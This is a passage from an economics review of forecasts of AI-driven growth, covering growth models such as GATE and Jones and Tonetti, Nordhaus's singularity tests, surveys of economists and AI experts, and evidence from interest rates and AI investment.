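The index is 0.95, just below 1, so growth does not explode. If population grows by 1% a year, growth instead approaches 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. This limit is extremely sensitive to the index, since an index of 0.90 would lower it to 9% and an index above 1 would make growth explode. The limit also has little bearing on this century, because the economy approaches it so slowly that growth is only 2.5% in 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%.

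In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as computers have. A 1% increase in knowledge then makes machines 9.96% better, and the index is 2.06. Subtracting 1 gives a scale effect of 1.06, so the hyperbolic formula that produced the 1960 doomsday date also applies. With initial growth of 4.2%, output would become infinite after 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or about 22 years. In the full model, this takes about 40 years from 2020 because the last tasks that humans still do slow growth. Growth is above 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040.

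Small revisions change these numbers substantially. About a month later, Jones presented new runs in which growth in the fast version reaches 13% instead of nearly 10%. The fast version has also already overestimated growth. Its simulated economy was growing by 4.2% in 2020, while American productivity has grown by only 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. This counts against the idea that the whole economy already behaves like the computer industry, though AI could still make it do so later.

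Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even the fast version is too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones considers. The speed of automation is also the main difference from the six-year simulation, so two findings about bottlenecks can both be right. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough, while Jones and Tonetti find that they delay one for decades if automation proceeds at speeds seen in the past.

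### GATE and other fast projections

The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a model in which investors choose how much to spend on computing. It has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into more capable AI, the second converts capability into a share of tasks automated, and the third is a semi-endogenous growth model that determines output and how much of it people reinvest. The parts form a loop because automation raises output, which pays for more computing.

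According to Cunningham, GATE's default settings give world growth of 30% a year by 2035. GATE's summaries also give growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and possibly more than 20% when it has automated only 30%. These last two figures must come from different settings, and they show that the speed of automation matters as much as its extent. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, unlimited automation of 30% of tasks roughly doubles output. Growth averages 3.6% a year if the automation takes 20 years, and almost 20% if it takes four.

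GATE also calculates that a perfectly informed planner would have invested about $25 trillion in 2025, more than a fifth of world output. Nobody came close to investing that much. Real investors do not know whether the model is right, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers, said he did not expect average American growth of 30% over the next decade, because his own timelines were longer and the model could be wrong. The default run is best read as a calculation of how fast growth could be if AI scaled as assumed and investors invested accordingly.

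Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model takes the speed of automation as an input. In the model, if AI takes over all tasks within 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year. Wages fall by about 85% because people then compete with cheap machines for every kind of work.

| Projection | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Saves costs on 4.6% of tasks within ten years | TFP growth 0.07 points a year higher |
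| Aghion and Bunel | Same formula, more favourable inputs | TFP growth 0.68 points a year higher |
| Jones and Tonetti, main version | Continues past automation | 2.5% growth in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Makes all machines improve like computers | Nearly 10% growth in 2040, infinite output before 2060 |
| Korinek and Suh | Takes over all tasks within 20 years | About 18% growth |
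| *GATE*, default settings | Takes over most tasks within two decades | 30% growth by 2035 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Does all software research and 5% of work elsewhere | Infinite output within six years |

The projections are mostly answers to different questions, so averaging them would make little sense. Each result follows fairly directly from the assumptions in the middle column, and the models provide little evidence about which of those will come true.

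### How to read measurements of automated research

AI laboratories can observe the research loop before it shows up in economic growth. Jones notes, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Such scores show that AI can do some of the work of research, but research also involves choosing questions, running slow experiments and interpreting the results.

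The bottleneck formula helps interpret estimates of the share of research that AI does. If σ is 0.5 and the other tasks stay the same, unlimited automation of half the work doubles research effort. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% increases research effort tenfold. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research and speed up only modestly, then speed up greatly as it automates the last few tasks. So a low share is weak evidence against a later explosion, and even a rapid rise in the share is weak evidence that one has begun.

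Even a large speed-up would not prove that the loop sustains itself. If AI made research ten times as productive, but each further advance raised research effort by too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress would jump and then slow down. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, a laboratory would have to measure λm/β. It could hold its stock of chips fixed and check whether the software's rate of improvement kept rising as better AI took over the research. If computing power grew at the same time, the extra chips could explain the faster progress.

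### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus looks for signs of the transition in ordinary economic statistics. He starts from a model with two inputs, labour and information capital such as computers and software. If capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), capital's share of income rises towards 100% and growth keeps accelerating. In an example with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital productivity rising by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

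| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear, elasticity near 1 | A 2025 estimate of about 0.4–0.5 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, within the postwar range |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Labour's share at a record low |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | No | Growth in capital input has fallen |
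| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Information technology still only a few percent of value added |
| Productivity is rising outside information technology | No | A small set of industries accounts for most recent gains |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, was not near. His model reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes about 80%. By extrapolating the two trends that pointed toward a singularity, he estimated that it would arrive around 2100 or later.

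The third test has moved furthest. Labour's share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). By a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, workers received 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which that share is below half (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*).

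Capital's share, counted as everything that does not go to labour, rose from 36.1% to 47.2% in a little over 26 years, or 0.42 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 2104, almost the same date that Nordhaus calculated a decade ago. At the pace of the latest quarter it would reach 80% in about 2035, but one quarter is far too short a period to extrapolate from. Capital's share also includes ordinary profits, which can rise for reasons other than machines replacing workers.

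Capital's share of income may not be a reliable test for accelerating growth. In the main version of Jones and Tonetti's model, the share stays near 36% while growth accelerates, because machines take over new tasks but also make the tasks they already do cheaper. If some tasks are never automated, the share eventually falls to zero. A flat or falling share therefore does not rule out a large acceleration.

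The elasticity test has the same weakness. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which production generates data that let machines take over more tasks. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, even without Nordhaus's assumption that capital easily replaces labour. Data or capital alone would produce only finite growth, but each makes the other more useful.

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck challenges Brynjolfsson's optimism about productivity, finding that labour input growth has slowed enough to explain the whole measured rise in TFP growth. Capital input growth has also fallen, which is hard to reconcile with an AI investment boom unless the statistics miss a lot of intangible capital.

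The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows a set of indicators based on Nordhaus's six. It uses several so that no single one decides the result, and warns that even if every indicator were positive, that would be consistent with a takeoff but wouldn't prove one is coming. That caution seems right, particularly since a software-only loop could run inside a few companies for some time before it affected national statistics.

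### Which numbers come from history

Historical data support some of the numbers in these models much better than others:

| Number | Basis |
|---|---|
| Investment (20% of output) and depreciation (5%) | National accounts, at ordinary growth rates |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | 20th-century research, done by people |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | Economies in which people still do many tasks |
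| How much faster machines improve than people | National accounts, combined with ChatGPT's estimates of past automation |
| How fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year) | Jones and Tonetti's introspection, checked against low measured growth |
| How fast AI will take over tasks | No direct precedent; modellers borrow the speed of computers or extrapolate AI trends |
| Returns to research that AI does by itself | Almost no data |
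| How much people would invest at 30% growth | No data |
| Share of tasks that will always need people | No data |

The numbers based on historical data come from an economy that always needed people, and they might change once people are no longer needed. For example, σ could rise if AI found ways to redesign production around the tasks it does well, or fall if the last human tasks were ones that nothing else could replace.

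Jones and Tonetti ran their model under three scenarios: 3% of tasks always stay human, human tasks dwindle towards zero but never disappear, or machines eventually do everything. In the main version, the three income paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth falls towards 0.5% if 3% of tasks stay human and becomes infinite if none do.

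## What economists, AI experts, forecasters and investors expect

There is almost no historical data on how quickly AI will take over work, so growth forecasters have to rely on judgement about it. Researchers have collected such judgements in surveys and tried to infer them from interest rates and investment. Most people surveyed expect American growth to stay close to its recent rate. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s.

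### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" who had been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and the researchers paid participants for their time.

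Participants first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. Each scenario describes what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as humans, not how widely people use it.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Half of those that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
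| Moderate | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47% |
| Rapid | Does years of research in months or days | Better than every freelancer | Help in any home or factory | 14% |

The other groups gave similar answers. The average probability of rapid progress was 13% among superforecasters, 16% among AI experts and 18% among the public.

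### Growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% with rapid AI

Participants then forecast average American GDP growth over two five-year periods, first given everything they believed and then assuming rapid AI progress. These are the medians, with the typical participant's 80% range in the last column:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI | 80% range, 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
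| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' 2.5% is optimistic compared with most government and private forecasts. Eight of nine such forecasts for 2025–2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extended to the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. But nothing in the table is close to the tenfold increase in growth that Davidson considers.

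Forecasts varied widely around the medians, especially among AI experts. In the rapid-progress scenario, the middle half of economists forecast growth between 3.0% and 4.5% in the late 2040s, while the middle half of AI experts forecast between 3.1% and 10%. A quarter of the AI experts also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 15.9% or more.

### Why economists expect so little from rapid AI

Economists most often pointed to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and economists expected the same of AI. They also thought that ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change would offset some of the gains, and that shortages of power, chips and data centres would limit the speed of AI deployment. Some worried that rapid progress could reduce output by causing social unrest or a catastrophe.

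Participants whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

The economists expect faster AI progress to raise growth only modestly. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. The average of these medians, weighted by the average probability of each scenario, is 2.6%. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two proportionally, increases the weighted average to only 3.0%.

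Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by breaking down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Individual economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of it, disagreement about growth within a scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%. This contradicts Cunningham's view that people disagree mostly about AI rather than economics.

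But the 0.3% is probably too low. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so if two economists disagree about which of those to expect, it counts this as a disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have imagined different kinds of AI when they read the same description. Cunningham, by contrast, compared published forecasts, including some from people in the AI industry whose views are more extreme than almost anyone's in the survey.

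Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) respond that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they are very optimistic about AI's capabilities. They suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, which is still more than the median economist in the survey expected with rapid AI progress.

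### Newer survey rounds

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its participants have become more confident that AI will progress rapidly, but it is less clear that they expect much faster growth. In a round that ended in March 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the study by Karger and colleagues. But the median forecast for 2030 growth under rapid progress was lower, at 3.0% compared with 3.3%.

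In April and May, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. On the question's scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

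In the June and July round, experts forecast growth outside the United States. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Experts expected poorer countries to gain less, partly because some thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The median forecast for poorer countries was close to 6%, about the rate they achieved in the 2000s.

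Economists were only 23% of LEAP's experts in the round that ended in March, compared with 57% in the earlier study, and AI specialists gave higher forecasts than economists in both. The 5% is therefore not evidence that economists have raised their forecasts since they gave 3.5% for the United States.

Some individuals' forecasts are far from the average. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster, gave a 49% probability to rapid progress and 3% to slow progress in a February 2026 survey. A public wager also implies much more optimism than the surveys. The EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within one year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, so the bet would break even at a probability of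 20%. One wager shows only that two people disagree about that number, but its terms are clear, and measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions.

### How the question changes the answer

A 2018 survey by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus is often cited as evidence that economists rule out explosive growth. Davidson reports that the experts' average forecast for growth in world income per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%.

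Davidson has three reservations about this survey. The experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. They saw growth data for 1900–2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration or AI. Nobody asked them about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. Their answers fit normal curves, which would make explosive growth extremely improbable, but are technically consistent with a probability of up to 9%.

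Asking for an average creates another problem, because an expert could have predicted explosive growth from 2090 and still have been confident that the average would stay below 5%. Eighty years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth would average 4.8% a year.

Karger and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking about five-year periods, and they did mention advanced AI. But they prominently displayed past data next to each question, which they say may have anchored the forecasts too closely to recent history. Their chart of GDP growth goes back only to about 1980. Researchers could measure the effect by showing a random half of the participants a chart of growth over the last ten thousand years.

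Their questions also reveal little about the chance of extremely fast growth. If an economist gives 7% as the 90th percentile, the chance of growth above 7% is one in ten, but the chance of growth above 30% could be anything from zero to one in ten. The range also assumes rapid progress. If that scenario has a 14% chance, and growth has a 10% chance of exceeding 7% within it, the scenario contributes 1.4 percentage points to the overall chance of growth above 7%. The other scenarios may add to that. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about very fast growth, and its 2023 report shows that the superforecasters considered it very unlikely this century.

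Small differences in wording can change what a percentage means. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that an early round had asked participants what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. The institute had reported the answers as probabilities, and it corrected the report. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress, but someone could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel would judge the best match, so the answers are closer to ordinary probabilities. If later LEAP rounds kept the original question, wording may explain part of the rise from 10% to 20%.

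Survey answers are hard to interpret when the question is vague. In October 2026, 54% of 94 economists told the Financial Times that many or nearly all G20 economies would gain significantly from AI within ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026). An economist could agree with that whether they expected an extra 0.5 or 10 percentage points of growth a year.

Another approach is to ask people about AI and calculate growth from their answers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this with American adults in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The median answers matched a scenario in which GDP rises by 8% by 2030. This is presumably on top of ordinary growth, which would itself exceed 8% over four years, and would add about two percentage points a year. When asked directly about growth, the public in the other survey forecast a total of only 2.4%. The samples and dates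 differ, but the gap suggests that people who expect a lot from AI do not necessarily forecast high GDP growth.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets offer a way to learn what people expect without asking them. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In the standard model,

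r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, a certain rise in growth from 2% to 30% raises the rate by 28 percentage points. Expecting human extinction should also raise rates, since people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting either outcome within 30 years.

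This is good evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth, but weak evidence against a modest probability of it. Suppose that consumption either grows by 2% a year for 30 years, or grows by 2% for 15 years and then by 30% for another 15. It ends up 1.8 times its present level in the first case and 69 times in the second. With θ equal to 1, the value today of a dollar in 30 years depends on the average of 1 divided by consumption across the two futures. The very rich future contributes almost nothing to that average, so it hardly affects the interest rate until it becomes likely:

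| Probability of explosive growth | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 25% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 7.0 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points |

A higher θ makes little difference at the top of the table, because a 10% chance of unlimited wealth could raise the rate by at most 0.35 points. A change that small is easy to confuse with the effects of government borrowing or monetary policy.

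The argument also assumes that the people who set interest rates expect to share in the gains. If workers expect AI to cut their wages, they may save more, which would push rates down. Markets can also be wrong, and an investor who is sure that they are may still have to wait many years to profit.

### What AI investment can reveal

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI must become to justify the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which could bankrupt the companies if profits don't follow. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026, mostly from the companies themselves, is $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

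In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity suddenly rises, the company invests heavily until its equipment has caught up, so the surge in investment can be much larger than the rise in productivity. For example, a company with $100 of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year, normally invests $10 a year. If it now wants $270 of equipment and closes the gap over three years, it must invest about $73 a year, more than seven times as much. The five companies' investment also rises about sevenfold between 2022 and 2027, and they calculate that this implies a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by 2.7.

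That boom alone adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, more than one point a year. Their larger numbers come from assuming a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years. If both occur, the total gain by 2030 is 40 or 58 points (they give both figures). After 2030, they estimate from stock prices that the chance of another boom is about 4% a year.

| Result | Evidence used | Main assumption |
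|---|---|---|
| AI-sector productivity rises 2.7-fold | Company spending, including an estimate for 2027 | The last dollar invested just breaks even |
| Up to 58 points of extra GDP by 2030 | Industry forecasts, used loosely | Two more chances of an equal boom, at 50% each |
| 4% annual chance of a boom after 2030 | Stock prices | The model correctly links prices to future booms |

Wachter and Wachter expect long-run growth of about 7% a year. Most of this seems to come from a 4% annual chance of a 170% jump, which averages 6.8% a year. There would be no jump in 24 years out of 25, so the 7% does not describe a typical year. In the same model, real interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, because the outlook is so uncertain that people still want safe savings. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points. Low interest rates are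 therefore compatible with a high average growth forecast if most of the growth comes from rare jumps.

The estimate of 2.7 is what would justify the spending, rather than a forecast. Companies might overinvest because they fear losing to a rival, and a company can profit by taking customers from competitors without making the economy more productive. Telecommunications companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when their investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, and many later failed. AI investment is on course for 2.4% of GDP in 2026. In December, macroeconomists polled by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School saw little risk of a recession soon, but named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next one, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

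### How far to trust them

Economists, superforecasters and AI experts have different training and incentives, so the fact that none of these groups expects a large change in American growth by 2030 is some evidence against one. Superforecasters also have a proven record, but they earned it mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting growth 25 years ahead. The groups are not fully independent, since they all looked at the same charts. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. In the last comparable test, the median professional forecast missed the productivity boom of the 1990s until it was nearly over.

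Forecasts have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress too. In the spring of 2026, the median expert in the LEAP survey expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours. Employees of AI companies may see such advances earlier, but they also benefit when investors expect fast growth, and people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it.

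One possible compromise is to trust AI experts about what AI will be able to do and economists about how the economy will respond. This works well for AI that people have to install, learn and supervise, because economists have studied many technologies like that. It works less well for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to reorganise their work around them, and such AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Regulation, construction and public acceptance would still cause some delay, but no past case shows how much.

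The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check the predictions as results come in. By 2030 it will know how close average growth came to 2.5%, the median forecast of three of the four groups. The more interesting disagreement is about growth under rapid AI progress, which economists expect to be 3.5% and AI experts expect to be 10%. Those forecasts can be tested only if rapid progress happens.
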